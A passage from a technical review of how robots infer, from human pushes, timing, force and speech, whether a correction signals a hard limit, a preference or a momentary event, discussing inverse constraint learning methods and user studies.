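$Z(C)$ is the sum of $e^{R}$ over every permitted path. The rewards are fixed, so the demonstrations become more probable only if $Z(C)$ gets smaller. The best set of limits therefore removes as much of this sum as possible without ruling out any demonstrated path. If a person could easily have earned more reward by going somewhere but never went there, we infer that a limit stopped them.

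Suppose the reward on the two routes to the table is known to be minus ten times the path length. Without limits, the detour has a probability of 4.7%, so five detours in a row have a probability of about 1 in 4 million. If a limit forbids crossing the laptop, the detour is the only route left, so five detours are certain and therefore about 4 million times more likely than without the limit.

If $C$ could be any set, the best choice would always be to forbid everything that nobody had demonstrated. Scobee and Sastry therefore build $C$ from small pieces, each of which bans one state, action or feature. At each step, the algorithm adds the ban that removes the most remaining probability without conflicting with a demonstration. It stops when another ban would barely improve the match between predicted and observed behaviour. This greedy procedure may not find the best combination, but they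 prove that it always removes at least 63% as much probability as the best combination of the same size.

In one test, 16 volunteers walked across a room with an obstacle on the floor. The algorithm inferred an obstacle in the middle of the room, but it also banned three clear squares of floor. In a simulated grid, it missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because the goal was to the right and hardly anyone would have made that move anyway. A limit changes behaviour only where people would otherwise have crossed it, so a robot can't learn a ban on carrying coffee over laptops from trips that had no reason to pass over a laptop.

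Assuming a known reward is often sensible. *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (2024) argues that many robots simply need the shortest path or time. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the more candid reason that methods assume an observable reward to guarantee identifiability. Safe MPC Alignment makes the same assumption when its designer writes the task cost.

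The method fails when the user's preferences and limits are both unknown. In the laptop example, the 4-million-to-one result compares a person with a limit to one who doesn't mind crossing the laptop at all. Someone with a penalty of 3 per metre would take the detour on 99.75% of trips, and would take five detours in a row with probability 98.8%. A limit therefore makes the data only 1.01 times as likely as this penalty does. Nearly all the evidence for a limit was evidence that the person disliked the crossing for some reason, and the result favoured a limit because the comparison included no other reason.

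Scobee and Sastry's experiment suggests a partial remedy. They had no formula for how people like to walk, so they learned the reward from recordings made in the same room before the obstacle was added. A robot could similarly learn how someone likes to move a mug when there is no laptop on the table. But any limit or dislike involving the laptop appears only when the laptop is back, so the robot can't use the earlier recordings to tell them apart. This hardly matters for an obstacle on the floor, because people's avoidance of it is clearly more than a mild preference.

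*Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (2021) extends Scobee and Sastry's method to soft constraints. It also starts from demonstrations and a known basic reward, but explains the difference between the two with penalties that grow with the seriousness of the violation. The designer's choice of method thus determines whether the same detours count as evidence of a ban or of a penalty. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) also takes the reward as known. It explains that learning rewards and several constraints together would require some way of preferring certain combinations, because many combinations generate the same paths.

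The assumption of a known reward remains common. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) learns one constraint from several tasks, given a known reward for each task. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, call a known reward standard and then test what happens without one. Their method generates variations on the expert's behaviour that would have earned more reward and treats them as probable violations, since the expert would otherwise have chosen them. A person who merely dislikes the direct route would mislead this method in the same way as Scobee and Sastry's.

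In the test, Zhang and colleagues replaced the true reward with a neural network trained to predict it. On a simulated four-legged robot with a limit on joint speed, average violations rose from 15.3 to 89.4. The method depends on how the reward changes from place to place, and a network can predict values well while getting those changes wrong. Training the network to match the changes too reduced violations to 67.0 on that task, and to about the original level on two of the other four. In both versions, however, the network learned from the true reward, which a robot learning someone's preferences would not have.

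### Learning limits when rewards differ

*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) does not need a known reward because it does not try to explain the demonstrations. Its method uses demonstrations from several people who obey the same limits but pursue different goals, such as drivers who turn left and drivers who turn right. It assumes that every demonstration was safe and that each limit caps the average of some weighted sum of known features. So if two ways of driving are safe, following one on some days and the other on the rest is safe too. The method treats any behaviour whose average features match such a mixture as safe. A car could then pursue a new goal, such as going straight on, as long as its behaviour stayed within this set.

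The guarantee is strong, because nothing in the set can break a true limit, whatever the demonstrators wanted. The demonstrations alone could not support this guarantee for any larger set. But the method never learns that anything outside the set is forbidden. It only permits what is inside, so a preference shared by all the demonstrators restricts the robot as much as a shared limit would. If they all took the detour because it was only 30 cm longer, the robot would not be allowed to cross the laptop later, even if nobody minded.

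Lindner and colleagues also prove that when two people share limits but have different goals, there may be no single penalty that explains how both behave. Whether this helps tell limits from penalties depends on the kind of limit. With a cap on average cost, the best behaviour can involve chance, such as taking a risky shortcut on one trip in ten, and a fixed penalty has trouble reproducing that. With an outright ban and a finite number of routes and goals, a large enough penalty will reproduce everyone's behaviour. Observing people with different goals can still help when the limit is a ban, because some have more to gain from the forbidden route than others.

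### Feedback that mixes safety and taste

*Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) is another method that relies on separate labels for preference and safety, which a push doesn't supply. In *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, Lin and Brown do without them. They suppose that the reward behind user $z$'s judgements has two parts:

$$r(s,a,z)=r_{\text{user}}(s,a,z)+r_{\text{share}}(s,a)$$

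The first part, the personal reward, varies between users. The second is the same for everyone and equals $-K$ in unsafe situations and zero elsewhere. If $K$ is more than $2L$ times the largest personal reward at any step, where $L$ is the number of steps, personal rewards can never make up for one unsafe step. With ten steps and personal rewards between $-1$ and 1, $K$ has to be above 20. All users then rank every safe behaviour above every unsafe one, and a single reward model learned from enough of their judgements will do the same.

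But that model also learns the users' tastes, and if one group supplies most of the judgements, it learns mainly theirs. Lin and Brown therefore don't add the learned reward to the reward for a new task. They learn a range of skills, each matching what some kind of user prefers, and train the robot to do the new task by switching between those skills. Because users of every kind avoid unsafe behaviour, the skills should avoid it too.

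Across six simulated tasks, two versions of this method had 2% and 3% as many safety violations as a robot that pursued only the task reward, and earned 92% and 93% of the reward of a robot that knew the true safety rule. Adding the learned reward to the task reward with equal weight left 5% of the violations but earned 82% of the reward. A comparison method that received judgements about safety alone did best, with 1% of the violations and no loss of reward, so it is still useful to collect those judgements separately. A formula produced all the judgements, and safety got worse when the researchers reversed some of them at random.

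The method treats whatever people agree on as a safety limit, which is reasonable when there are many users but works poorly in a home kitchen. If everyone finds it ugly when a robot swings a mug close to their face, the method counts that taste as safety. It would also mistake a real limit for a preference if only one person had to keep nuts away from a particular shelf because of an allergy. A robot with a single user has nobody else to compare that person with. It could look for what stays the same across the person's different tasks, but a lasting dislike of coffee near laptops would stay the same too.

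### Which observations help

An observation helps tell explanations apart to the extent that they predict it differently. A robot could keep a probability for each explanation of a push and update it after every observation, as Bobu and colleagues do for preferences and reliability. Suppose that after one push away from the laptop, the robot assigns a probability of 0.2 to a limit, 0.5 to a preference and 0.3 to a passing event. The numbers in the table are invented, and the last two rows show alternatives that could each follow the second push.

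| Observation | How likely under a limit, a preference, a passing event | Probabilities afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Second push, same setting | 0.95, 0.6, 0.05 | 0.38, 0.59, 0.03 |
| Then a third push, when the detour is costly | 0.95, 0.1, 0.05 | 0.85, 0.14, 0.004 |
| Or the person lets the mug cross, when the detour is costly | 0.05, 0.9, 0.95 | 0.03, 0.92, 0.05 |

The second push nearly rules out a passing event as the explanation, because whatever prompted the first push should be gone, but it does much less to distinguish a limit from a preference. The difficult detour does distinguish them, since someone with an ordinary preference would probably accept the crossing to avoid that detour. A limit becomes the leading explanation if the person pushes anyway, and very unlikely if they let the mug cross. So the robot needs to observe the person at different times to learn whether a wish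 lasts, and with easier and harder detours to learn how binding it is.

The likelihoods contain assumptions that could mislead the robot. The 0.05 for a passing event is reasonable if the second push comes the next day, but not if it comes ten seconds later, when the hand may still be there. The 0.6 for a preference is more misleading. If the robot applied it to ten further pushes in the original setting, the probability of a limit would rise from 0.2 to over 97%, although a person with a strong preference would also push every time. The error comes from treating all preferences as equally mild. A better model would include preferences of several strengths. Repeated pushes in the same setting would then shift probability from mild preferences to strong ones, without changing the odds between a very strong preference and a limit.

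The most informative observation, a person pushing the robot away from the laptop even when the detour is inconvenient, is also awkward to get. The robot has to set off towards the laptop with a mug of coffee, and if nobody is watching, the lack of a push means nothing. It is safer to observe how the person behaves. If they carry their own coffee the long way round a crowded table, they have shown that they will accept an inconvenient detour without the robot having to test them, though people may allow themselves things that they wouldn't allow a robot.

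A search found no published model that weighs all three readings against each other, though it may have missed one. The closest models each leave something out. In *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, Papadimitriou and Brown (2024) give every feature a yes-or-no variable for whether it is a constraint and a weight for how serious a violation is. They infer both from demonstrations that people have sorted into groups such as good, bad and very bad, and from how far apart people say the groups are. These groupings give more information than a choice between two routes. But the yes-or-no variable only switches a finite penalty on or off, and the method takes the person's other preferences as known. Lin and Brown allow for unknown tastes alongside safety, but not for a reason that disappears. Wang and Fitzgerald's method (November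 2026) learns from both the correction and what the robot was doing before it, but interprets all of it as preference.

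## Whether force, timing and direction reveal the reason

Seeing how someone responds to a long detour takes time, and the robot may have to carry coffee towards a laptop to do it. The robot can measure the strength, direction, start and end of a push as it happens. It seems plausible that people push harder, sooner or longer to prevent danger than to correct a motion they merely dislike. If so, a robot might be able to tell a limit from a mild preference after one push.

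Pang, Anderson-Watson and Fitzsimons tested nearly this idea in *Ergodic Imitation with Corrections*, a study from Pennsylvania State University. They predicted that people would correct collisions and other safety errors earlier, more strongly and for longer than slight departures from a good path.

### Eleven staged mistakes

Eight people supervised a seven-jointed arm in three tasks: putting a round peg into a hole, pouring foam balls from a cup into a basket, and drawing a square on a whiteboard and then erasing it. The researchers programmed 11 mistakes of three kinds. In a substandard error, the arm finished the task by a roundabout route. In a task failure, it didn't finish, for instance because it chose the wrong hole. In a safety error, it hit something or moved into the space near the participant.

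Participants saw one correct run of each task. They then watched every mistake eight times, mixed in random order with eight more correct runs, and could push the arm or press an emergency stop. The researchers measured contact time as the time the arm spent off its programmed path, and force as the average joint torque during that time.

| Task | Staged mistakes | Did contact time differ between mistakes? | Did force differ? |
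|---|---|---|---|
| Peg in hole | 2 task failures, 2 safety | Yes ($p=0.020$) | Yes, between every pair |
| Pouring | 1 substandard, 1 task failure, 2 safety | No ($p=0.67$) | Yes, between most pairs |
| Drawing and erasing | 3 task failures | No ($p=0.065$) | Yes, between every pair but one |

Contact time gave the prediction almost no support. The only significant differences were in the peg task, between one safety error and one of the task failures, and between the two safety errors. People even spent about as long pushing the arm on correct runs as on faulty ones.

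Force varied between mistakes, but not in a way that separated safety errors from other mistakes. In the peg task, force differed between the two safety errors and also between the two task failures. In the drawing task, force differed between mistakes even though none was a safety error.

Only the pouring task compared safety errors with something like a preference error. The safety errors were collisions with an obstacle and with the basket, and the other error, classed as substandard, was an exaggerated swing over the obstacle. People pushed especially hard in response to one of the two collisions. This response to a single error in one task is the study's best evidence that danger makes people push harder.

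The differences in force also have a mechanical cause. The arm behaved like a spring with a stiffness of 300 newtons per metre, so holding it 10 cm off its path took about 30 newtons and holding it 2 cm off took about 6, whatever the person's reason. Pang and colleagues accept that this may explain part of the result but say it can't explain all of it, because people sometimes pushed harder on correct runs than on runs where the task would have failed. They suspect that participants had started to expect mistakes, in which case some of the strong pushes were not responses to actual mistakes.

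Contact time also depended on the robot's controller. People spent less time pushing when the arm replanned after each push than when it only gave way and sprang back. A designer who found that long pushes mean danger with one controller would have to test that again with another.

The $p$-values for force are as small as $10^{-106}$, which implies that the tests treated each trial as an independent observation, although all the trials came from the same eight people. Such small values are good evidence that these people pushed differently in response to these mistakes, but a ninth person might show quite a different pattern.

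### Late, early and impatient

People typically responded two to four seconds after a mistake began. They tended to respond sooner to safety errors than to task failures, as predicted, but the study reports no statistical test of the difference. On correct runs, people first pushed the robot about three seconds after the start, so a three-second delay doesn't indicate a safety error, or even a mistake.

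The delay matters for Xie and colleagues' method, which goes wrong if people push only after the arm has crossed their limit. A push three seconds into a mistake may still come before that point, since an arm that has begun to drift towards someone may be far away.

Pang and colleagues make nearly the opposite assumption, that the motion just before a push was wrong. Their robot represents a task as a map of where the arm should spend its time. Demonstrations and the path as deformed by a push are added to the map with positive weights, while the motion before the push gets a negative weight. In one version, the motion the robot had planned for the next 1.5 seconds also gets a negative weight, in case the person was responding to motion they anticipated.

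The method was tested on an arm that had to carry a cup upright. Five demonstrations without corrections left the cup tilted by more than 20 degrees. One demonstration and four corrections reduced the error by over 30% when the robot learned only from the deformed paths, and by nearly 50% when it also learned what to avoid. The timing of the corrections helped the robot find the faulty stretch of motion without having to know why the person objected.

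People's faces may show a reaction before their hands do. In *Modeling Human Response to Robot Errors for Timely Error Detection* (2022), facial reactions began on average 0.02 seconds before the coded start of the error, though with a standard deviation of 2.21 seconds. Reactions also lasted longer for some types of error than others, but the study did not sort errors into safety and taste, and its data contained less than three minutes of reactions.

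Why are pushes late? Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, suggest that a supervisor may be distracted, may not notice a small error until it has grown, or may trust the machine to recover. While collecting data in simulated environments, they saw some of this happen. Sometimes the supervisor reacted too slowly, and sometimes the supervisor seemed to be waiting to see whether the machine would sort itself out. In their model, a person steps in when the errors in a recent window of time add up to more than a tolerance $\alpha$:

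$$\sum_{i=t-w}^{t}c(s_i,a_i)>\alpha$$

Here $c(s_i,a_i)$ is how bad the person thinks the machine's action was at step $i$, and $w$ is the length of the window. A more distracted person has a higher $\alpha$.

An example with invented numbers shows why timing is hard to interpret under this model. Suppose an attentive person with a tolerance of 5 dislikes a slightly crooked motion, which adds 1 point to their total every half second. A distracted person with a tolerance of 25 sees the arm moving toward someone's face, which adds 5 points every half second. Both totals exceed the tolerance at the sixth step, so both people push after three seconds. Zhu and colleagues avoid this problem by asking supervisors afterwards roughly how long they had let the robot's behavior continue.

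A push can also come from impatience. In the experiment with eight people and a simulated robot, Teegavarapu and colleagues compared moments when people took over with moments when they didn't. The robot's latest action was about equally good in both, but before takeovers, progress over the preceding steps had stalled or reversed. A simulated supervisor built on this rule ranked six learning algorithms in the same order as real supervisors did. This pattern can occur without danger, since a robot can stall in front of an empty shelf.

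Some people have their own rules for when to intervene. One participant in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) deliberately gave the robot some time to solve a problem before stepping in. A quick correction from that person might be a sign of urgency, but it would mean very little from someone who corrects everything immediately.

### The same mistake from a better robot

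People's timing also depends on what they expect of the robot. In the 2025 shape-sorting study, Wang and colleagues varied how well the arm performed and how clearly its motion revealed its target. "Predictable" motion took a short, efficient path. "Legible" motion exaggerated the path so an onlooker could guess the target hole early. "Illegible" motion started towards holes other than the target.

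When the motion was predictable or legible, people corrected the competent arm earlier, although the researchers had expected them to trust it and therefore correct it later.

| Motion | Arm on course to succeed in | Average time before a correction | Share of the path still to go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable | 75% of trials | 13.5 s | 14% |
| Predictable | 25% of trials | 14.3 s | 5% |
| Legible | 75% of trials | 13.6 s | 16% |
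| Legible | 25% of trials | 14.8 s | 4% |

Wang and colleagues suggest that people held the competent arm to a higher standard and corrected it at the first sign of trouble, while giving the poorly performing one the benefit of the doubt. They found no clear evidence that legible motion itself led to earlier corrections.

If this holds generally, the same person will correct the same mistake sooner as the robot improves. A robot that treated early pushes as signs of danger would infer increasing danger in a kitchen where only its skill had changed. The evidence isn't strong enough to be sure, because each combination of competence and legibility had only 10 participants and the timing analysis treated each correction as independent, although every person gave many. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that treating corrections this way may have overstated how certain the results are.

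The mistakes in that study were wrong holes and missed holes, so it can't show how people time corrections when someone might get hurt. It does give another reason to be cautious about treating force as a sign of alarm. More precise corrections took somewhat more effort, so someone who puts a lot of effort into a correction may be alarmed or may just be lining up a square block with its hole.

People also differ from each other. Gao, Zhu and Zhuang (2026), in *CALM*, asked 41 seated people to press a button when an approaching humanoid robot came as close as they found comfortable. With its arms fully extended, the robot stopped on average about 98 cm away, measured from its centre to the chair's centre. It would have had to stay 147 cm away to respect 80% of the stops. With its arms down, the average was between 62 and 67 cm, and the distance for 80% was 88 cm.

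Although these people were all judging comfort, a fifth of the stops with extended arms came at least half a metre before the average. A robot that compared strangers by how early they intervened could easily mistake a cautious person's discomfort for what a more relaxed person would consider an emergency. Even a stop for safety depends on the supervisor's own idea of what is safe. *Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams* (2018) therefore models people as intervening at the edge of the region they believe to be safe, which may differ from the region where the robot is actually safe.

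### What the moment of a push adds

None of this makes timing useless. In February 2026, Wang and colleagues asked whether it could help a robot work out where a person wanted an object to go. They used 3,585 corrections from the shape-sorting task. (The paper counts 120 participants and attributes the data to the 2025 study, which reports 60.)

They first trained a network to predict when people would step in, given the arm's motion and an assumed goal. Its inputs described how directly the arm was heading for the goal, how smoothly and efficiently it moved, and how clearly its motion revealed where it was going. This network predicted corrections better than one given only the motion's efficiency, which is what noisily rational models usually assume people respond to. People seem to respond to several aspects of a motion and to its recent history, not just to how good the current position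 is.

The robot can then turn the prediction around. If people who want goal $g$ would probably have stepped in at about time $t_c$, then a correction at $t_c$ is evidence for $g$. Wang and colleagues combined this with $c$, the place where the person took hold of the gripper and the direction in which they first moved it:

$$P(g\mid t_c,c,\xi)\propto P(t_c\mid g,\xi)^{0.8}\;P(c\mid g)^{0.2}$$

Here $\xi$ is the path the robot had planned. The exponents set how much each kind of evidence counts, and the researchers chose the values that gave the best results.

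As an invented example, suppose the first movement of the hand is twice as likely if the person wants the red hole as if they want the blue one. On its own, that gives red a probability of 67%. Suppose also that a correction at this moment is four times as likely if red is the goal, because the arm has just turned away from red. With a weight of 0.8 on the timing and 0.2 on the movement, the combined odds are $4^{0.8}\times 2^{0.2}\approx 3.5$ to 1, so the probability of red rises to 78% before the person has finished moving the arm.

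On the real corrections, the combination beat both timing alone and hand movement alone when the researchers excluded corrections from the last tenth of the path. When they included those, it did worse than hand movement alone. By that stage people were often taking hold of the gripper close to the hole, so the gripper's position already largely revealed the reason for the correction.

Timing added nothing once the robot knew where the person had let go, although Wang and colleagues had hoped it would help the robot learn "more precise constraints". They use "constraint" to mean the set of gripper positions from which a shape will drop into its hole. This isn't a limit on how the robot may move, so even a positive result wouldn't have shown that a robot can infer a prohibition from timing. They think timing might help more in tasks where the end of a correction is less informative. Pushing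 a mug away from a laptop is one such task, because people rarely let go where they want the mug to end up.

### The seconds before the push

Wang and Fitzgerald's November 2026 paper also uses the robot's motion before the person intervened. They kept only the 876 corrections made in the first 90% of the path. Most people evidently waited until the arm had almost finished.

Wang and Fitzgerald's method learns a value $V$ for each moment of the motion, meant to approximate how good the motion looks to the person. They compared each correction with the motion it replaced, and also compared moments from before the intervention under two alternative assumptions. The first was that the value falls at every step until the person acts, so that $V(x_t)>V(x_{t+1})$. The second was that it rises to a peak while the robot seems to be doing well, then drops.

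Comparisons from after the intervention worked particularly well for inferring the goal, while comparisons from before it, assuming a steady decline, worked best for forecasting how soon the person would step in. With the best weighting of the training data, forecasts were off by an average of 0.94 seconds when they used values learned from the motion before the intervention, and 1.18 seconds when they used values learned from point-by-point comparisons after it.

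Wang and Fitzgerald also trained two separate value functions and used them together. The combination did well on both tasks, but not significantly better than the best single method on either. It did about as well on people it hadn't seen in training, which is encouraging given how much people vary. However, everyone did the same task with the same arm, and Wang and Fitzgerald's forecasts were based on the assumption that the robot already had the right goal.

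When the researchers shuffled the order of the values before an intervention, most of the forecasts got worse, so the build-up to a correction carries information. A robot might use this to spot momentary corrections. If its motion had been looking steadily worse before a push, the motion was probably the cause, but a push without that build-up may have had another cause, such as a hand reaching for the laptop. Nobody in this study pushed the arm for that kind of reason, so the idea is untested. It would also share a weakness with situational confidence, since a push that the robot can't explain may only mean that the robot is missing a feature.

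### Sorting pushes by the response they call for

Another approach is to train a network on labelled pushes and let it find whatever patterns of force, timing and direction separate them. Lippi and colleagues did this for intended and accidental contact. Song, Liang and Zheng (2026), in *TATIC*, go further and sort brief intended pushes into five classes:

- Guide: bend the next stretch of the path in the direction of the push.
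- Yield: keep further out of the person's working area.
- Slow: follow the same path at a lower speed.
- Stop: hold still until the person taps the arm to resume.
- Switch: go to the other of two possible targets.

The robot starts from the usual estimate of contact torque in each joint. A push on one segment of an arm loads the joints between that segment and the base but not the joints beyond it, so the pattern of torques indicates which segment the person touched. The robot then searches for the contact point $s$ along that segment and the force $f$ that best reproduce the torques over a short run of readings:

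$$\min_{s,f}\;\tfrac12\sum_{r}\lVert\hat\tau_r-J(q_r,s)^\top f\rVert^2$$

$\hat\tau_r$ is the estimated contact torque in reading $r$, $q_r$ is the joint position, and $J^\top$ converts a force at the contact point into joint torques.

Next, the robot expresses the force relative to its direction of travel, so a shove from the left looks the same whether the arm is moving towards the window or the door. The robot also computes how far the contact point is from the edge of the shared working area, and how closely the push lines up with the direction out of that area and with the direction to each possible target. A temporal convolutional network, which detects patterns across a short window of past readings, uses all this to choose a class and estimate details such as how far to bend the path or how much to slow down.

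Song and colleagues recorded 500 pushes, each lasting between half a second and two seconds, and held back 15% of them for testing. The network's macro-F1, the unweighted average of its F1 scores for each class, was 0.904. A class's F1 score combines how often the network is right when it names that class with the share of that class's pushes it finds. The network scored highest on switch (0.951) and lowest on guide (0.862) and yield (0.879). It often confused guide and yield because people express both with a sideways push.

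That confusion shows how little direction alone can settle. A test of the network's inputs also shows this, and it shows that much of the network's performance depended on where a push happened. When the researchers gave the network only the arm's speed and the direction and size of the force, its macro-F1 fell to 0.583. Adding the distance to the edge of the working area raised the score to 0.712, and adding the alignment of the push with targets and exits raised it to 0.841. The remaining improvement came from adding the contact point and whether the robot's next step was ambiguous.

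Describing force relative to the direction of travel helped the network when the researchers rearranged the workspace. On 250 further pushes in new layouts, it scored 0.871, compared with 0.614 for a version that used fixed room coordinates. This result doesn't show that the network would work as well with new people. Song and colleagues don't report how many people supplied the pushes, and they list the lack of adaptation to individual users as a limitation. If only one or two people supplied them, the network may have learned their habits.

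The system also ran on a real arm that helped a person take apart a desktop computer. The robot handed over tools and put parts away while the person loosened fasteners, and it changed its motion in response to brief pushes. The paper presents this as a successful demonstration but gives no success rate, so it doesn't show how often the system misinterpreted a push.

Even a perfect version of this classifier would not reveal the reason for a push, because its classes describe only the response a person wants. For example, "yield" enlarges the zone that the arm must avoid. Someone repairing a computer might want that for ten seconds while their hand is inside the case, as a firm rule for every repair, or only when the robot has room to spare, and the classifier would label all three "yield". The designer sets how long some responses last, regardless of the push. "Guide" bends only a limited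 stretch of the path, while "switch" stays in the robot's plan for the task.

### From averages to a single push

Even if danger makes people push harder on average, a robot has to interpret one push at a time, and the forces people use to enforce limits and to express preferences may overlap. Suppose one person's pushes average 20 newtons for a limit and 15 for a preference, and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5. A 20-newton push is then only about 1.65 times as likely when the person is enforcing a limit as when they are expressing a preference. A robot that started with odds of 2 to 5 for a limit over a preference would move to about 3.3 to 5.

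If the robot doesn't know the person, the spread of forces is wider, because some people push harder than others whatever the reason. With a standard deviation of 10, the same push moves the odds only to about 2.3 to 5. With enough trials, the difference between the averages would be highly significant in both cases. Force could still be one useful clue among several, especially if the robot has learned how a particular person usually pushes.

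Safety errors and constraint violations only partly overlap. Most people accept small risks to save time, such as carrying a mug near the edge of a table, and may also have absolute rules about things that aren't dangerous, such as never putting shoes on the dining table. The safety errors studied by Pang and colleagues included bumping into a basket of foam balls, which a participant could reasonably have regarded as a nuisance. Even if safety errors draw stronger pushes, that would not show that constraint violations do.

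None of these experiments recorded whether a person meant a push as a limit, as a preference or as a response to a passing event. In the Penn State and Yale studies, the experimenters programmed the robot's mistakes, so they knew what it had done wrong but not how binding each participant considered the correction. None of the experiments included a passing event, such as a hand, child or cat entering the scene partway through a motion.

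An experimenter could assign people a reason for pushing the robot, but they might then act out how they think an urgent push looks. Letting them push for their own reasons would avoid this, but the experimenter would then have to ask them why they pushed soon after each push.

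## Whether words and questions settle the meaning

A robot can also ask people why they pushed, and people often explain without being asked. Someone who pushes the arm away from the laptop might say "never over the laptop", "a bit further away" or "wait, I'm reaching". The first describes a lasting limit, the second a preference, and the third a reason that will be gone in seconds. A person can say that they have a limit, whereas force and timing barely separate these cases and no detour can prove that the limit exists.

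Speech also leaves out details. "Stay away!" doesn't specify from what, and "a bit further" doesn't specify how many centimetres, but an accompanying push often supplies both details. Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues designed *QuickLAP* to learn from speech and pushes together.

### A push and a sentence in one update

The method extends Bajcsy and colleagues' update, in which each weight moves in proportion to how much the push changed its feature. It calls a language model twice, each time giving it the person's sentence and the amount the push changed each feature. In the first call, the model marks each feature $i$ as relevant ($r_i=1$) or irrelevant ($r_i=0$) to the sentence. In the second, it proposes a shift $\mu_i$ in each weight and gives a confidence $m_i$ between 0 and 1. "Steer clear of the cone" should produce one relevant feature and high confidence, while "Be careful" might involve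 several features and should produce lower confidence.

These outputs enter a Bayesian calculation in two places. The relevance marks set the prior, which is wide for features the sentence concerns and very narrow for the rest, so irrelevant weights hardly move. The method treats the proposed shift as a noisy measurement of the gap between the person's weight and the robot's, with less noise when confidence is high. The push enters through the noisily rational model, as before. The most probable new weight is then

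$$\hat\theta_i'=\hat\theta_i+\frac{\sigma_i^2\,\Delta\Phi_i+\mu_i}{\Lambda_i\sigma_i^2+1},\qquad \Lambda_i=\frac{1}{\alpha(r_i+\epsilon)},\qquad \sigma_i=k\,\frac{1-m_i}{m_i+\epsilon'}$$

where $\Delta\Phi_i$ is the change the push made to the feature, $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $k$ sets how quickly trust in the words grows with confidence, and $\epsilon$ and $\epsilon'$ are tiny numbers that prevent division by zero. For a relevant feature, the update is about $\alpha\Delta\Phi_i$ when confidence is near 0, which is what the robot would learn from the push alone. When confidence is near 1, it is about $\mu_i$.

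In the earlier worked example, the robot had weights of $-1$ for path length and $0$ for metres above the laptop, and a push changed the two features by $+0.12$ and $-0.20$. With $\alpha=1$, the value used in *QuickLAP*'s experiments, the push alone gives weights of $(-0.88, -0.20)$, and the arm still passes straight over the laptop. Now suppose the person also says "keep it off the laptop", and the language model marks only the laptop as relevant and proposes a shift of $-1$ with confidence 0.9. With $k=1$, the new weights are about $(-1, -0.99)$. The weight on path length stays at $-1$, so adding the words prevents the unintended learning that pushes alone tend to cause. The arm now follows the path the person pushed it onto.

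### What the words added

Abi Nader and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated arm that had to carry an object past a block. Pushing the arm clear of the block also moved it away from its goal, so the pushes were misleading on their own. They compared the learned weights with the true ones after scaling both sets to the same size. The error was 0.102 with pushes alone and 0.044 with pushes and words. Using only the relevance marks, without the proposed shift, gave an error of 0.100, so almost all of the improvement came from the language model's estimate of how far each weight should move.

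A version that left the push out of the update did just as well, with an error of 0.043, but its language model still received information about how the push had changed each feature. Abi Nader and colleagues attribute the result to this, and add that their simulated sentences closely matched the robot's features. When they withheld all information about the push, the error rose because the model couldn't identify what a phrase like "stay away from that thing" referred to.

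They also simulated a car whose driver mainly wanted to avoid traffic cones and other cars. The table gives the error after four interventions.

| Scene | Pushes alone | Pushes and relevance marks | Pushes and words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cone | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| Cone and puddle | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| Cone, puddle and car, three lanes | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Several of each, four lanes | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.21 |

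The method achieved the error reduction of over 70% reported in the paper's abstract only in the first two scenes. The reduction was 23% in the third and 35% in the fourth. Even the vague "Be careful" lowered the average error across the scenes to 0.28, from 0.51 with pushes alone, and "Steer clear of the cone" lowered it to 0.17.

In the first of two user studies that followed, 12 expert users corrected a simulated arm with a SpaceMouse while talking to it, and the version that left the push out of its update again did about as well as the full method. In the second, 15 non-experts corrected the simulated car with a steering wheel. This time the full method had lower error than both the version without the push ($p=0.015$) and pushes alone ($p=0.040$). Participants also ranked it above both, and found it more understandable and more collaborative than pushes alone, but not significantly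 easier to use or more predictable.

The non-experts often used phrases that didn't match the robot's features, such as "move to the right lane". The language model should then be less confident, so the push counts for more. One participant said "stay away" while steering towards the obstacle, and the words kept the car from learning the wrong behaviour from the steering. Another said "coin" instead of "cone", and the language model interpreted this correctly because the scene contained a cone and no coin.

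This is good evidence that words help a robot find out which preference a correction expresses, but not that they help it recognise a limit or a passing event. In most scenes, the simulated driver's true weights were 40 for cones and 2.5 for staying in lane, so the correct answer was still a trade-off between the two. In the user studies, the experimenters showed people the behaviour to teach beforehand, and it didn't change partway through.

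### "Never" as a larger number

*QuickLAP* still produces a set of weights, so it can represent "never over the laptop" only as a larger weight than "a bit further away", and perhaps not a much larger one. To keep learning stable, Abi Nader and colleagues cap each proposed shift in a weight at five times the change that the push made to the feature. In the example, the push reduced the distance above the laptop by 0.20 m, so no sentence could have moved that weight by more than 1. If a push doesn't change a feature, the cap is zero and words about that feature have no effect.

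So in the example, "never over the laptop" would leave the arm on the pushed path, with 10 cm of it still above the laptop. Suppose the person says "never" twice more, each time pushing the arm all the way round. The laptop weight reaches about $-2$ and the arm clears the laptop. But if boxes later make the way round 5 cm longer, passing over the laptop's corner scores better again, and the robot will break an absolute rule that the person has stated three times.

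The method handles "Wait, I'm reaching" no better, because it assumes that preferences stay fixed within an episode. If the language model took the sentence to be about the laptop, it would change the laptop weight, and the change would remain after the person withdrew their hand. Speech also takes time to process. In the first user study, recording a sentence, transcribing it and calling the language model twice took roughly three to six seconds. An arm that yields to the hand can move out of the way in time, but it may start moving back before the system has processed what the person said.

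To represent "never", a robot needs somewhere to put a limit. *From Language to Logic* (2026), a design for robot navigation, keeps the two kinds of wish apart. Soft preferences, such as favouring the pavement over the grass, become costs on a map. Hard limits become formulas in signal temporal logic, a notation for how measured quantities must behave over time, and the planner has to satisfy them. The same notation can describe a temporary limit:

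$$\square\,(\text{hand near laptop}\Rightarrow d\ge 0.3)$$

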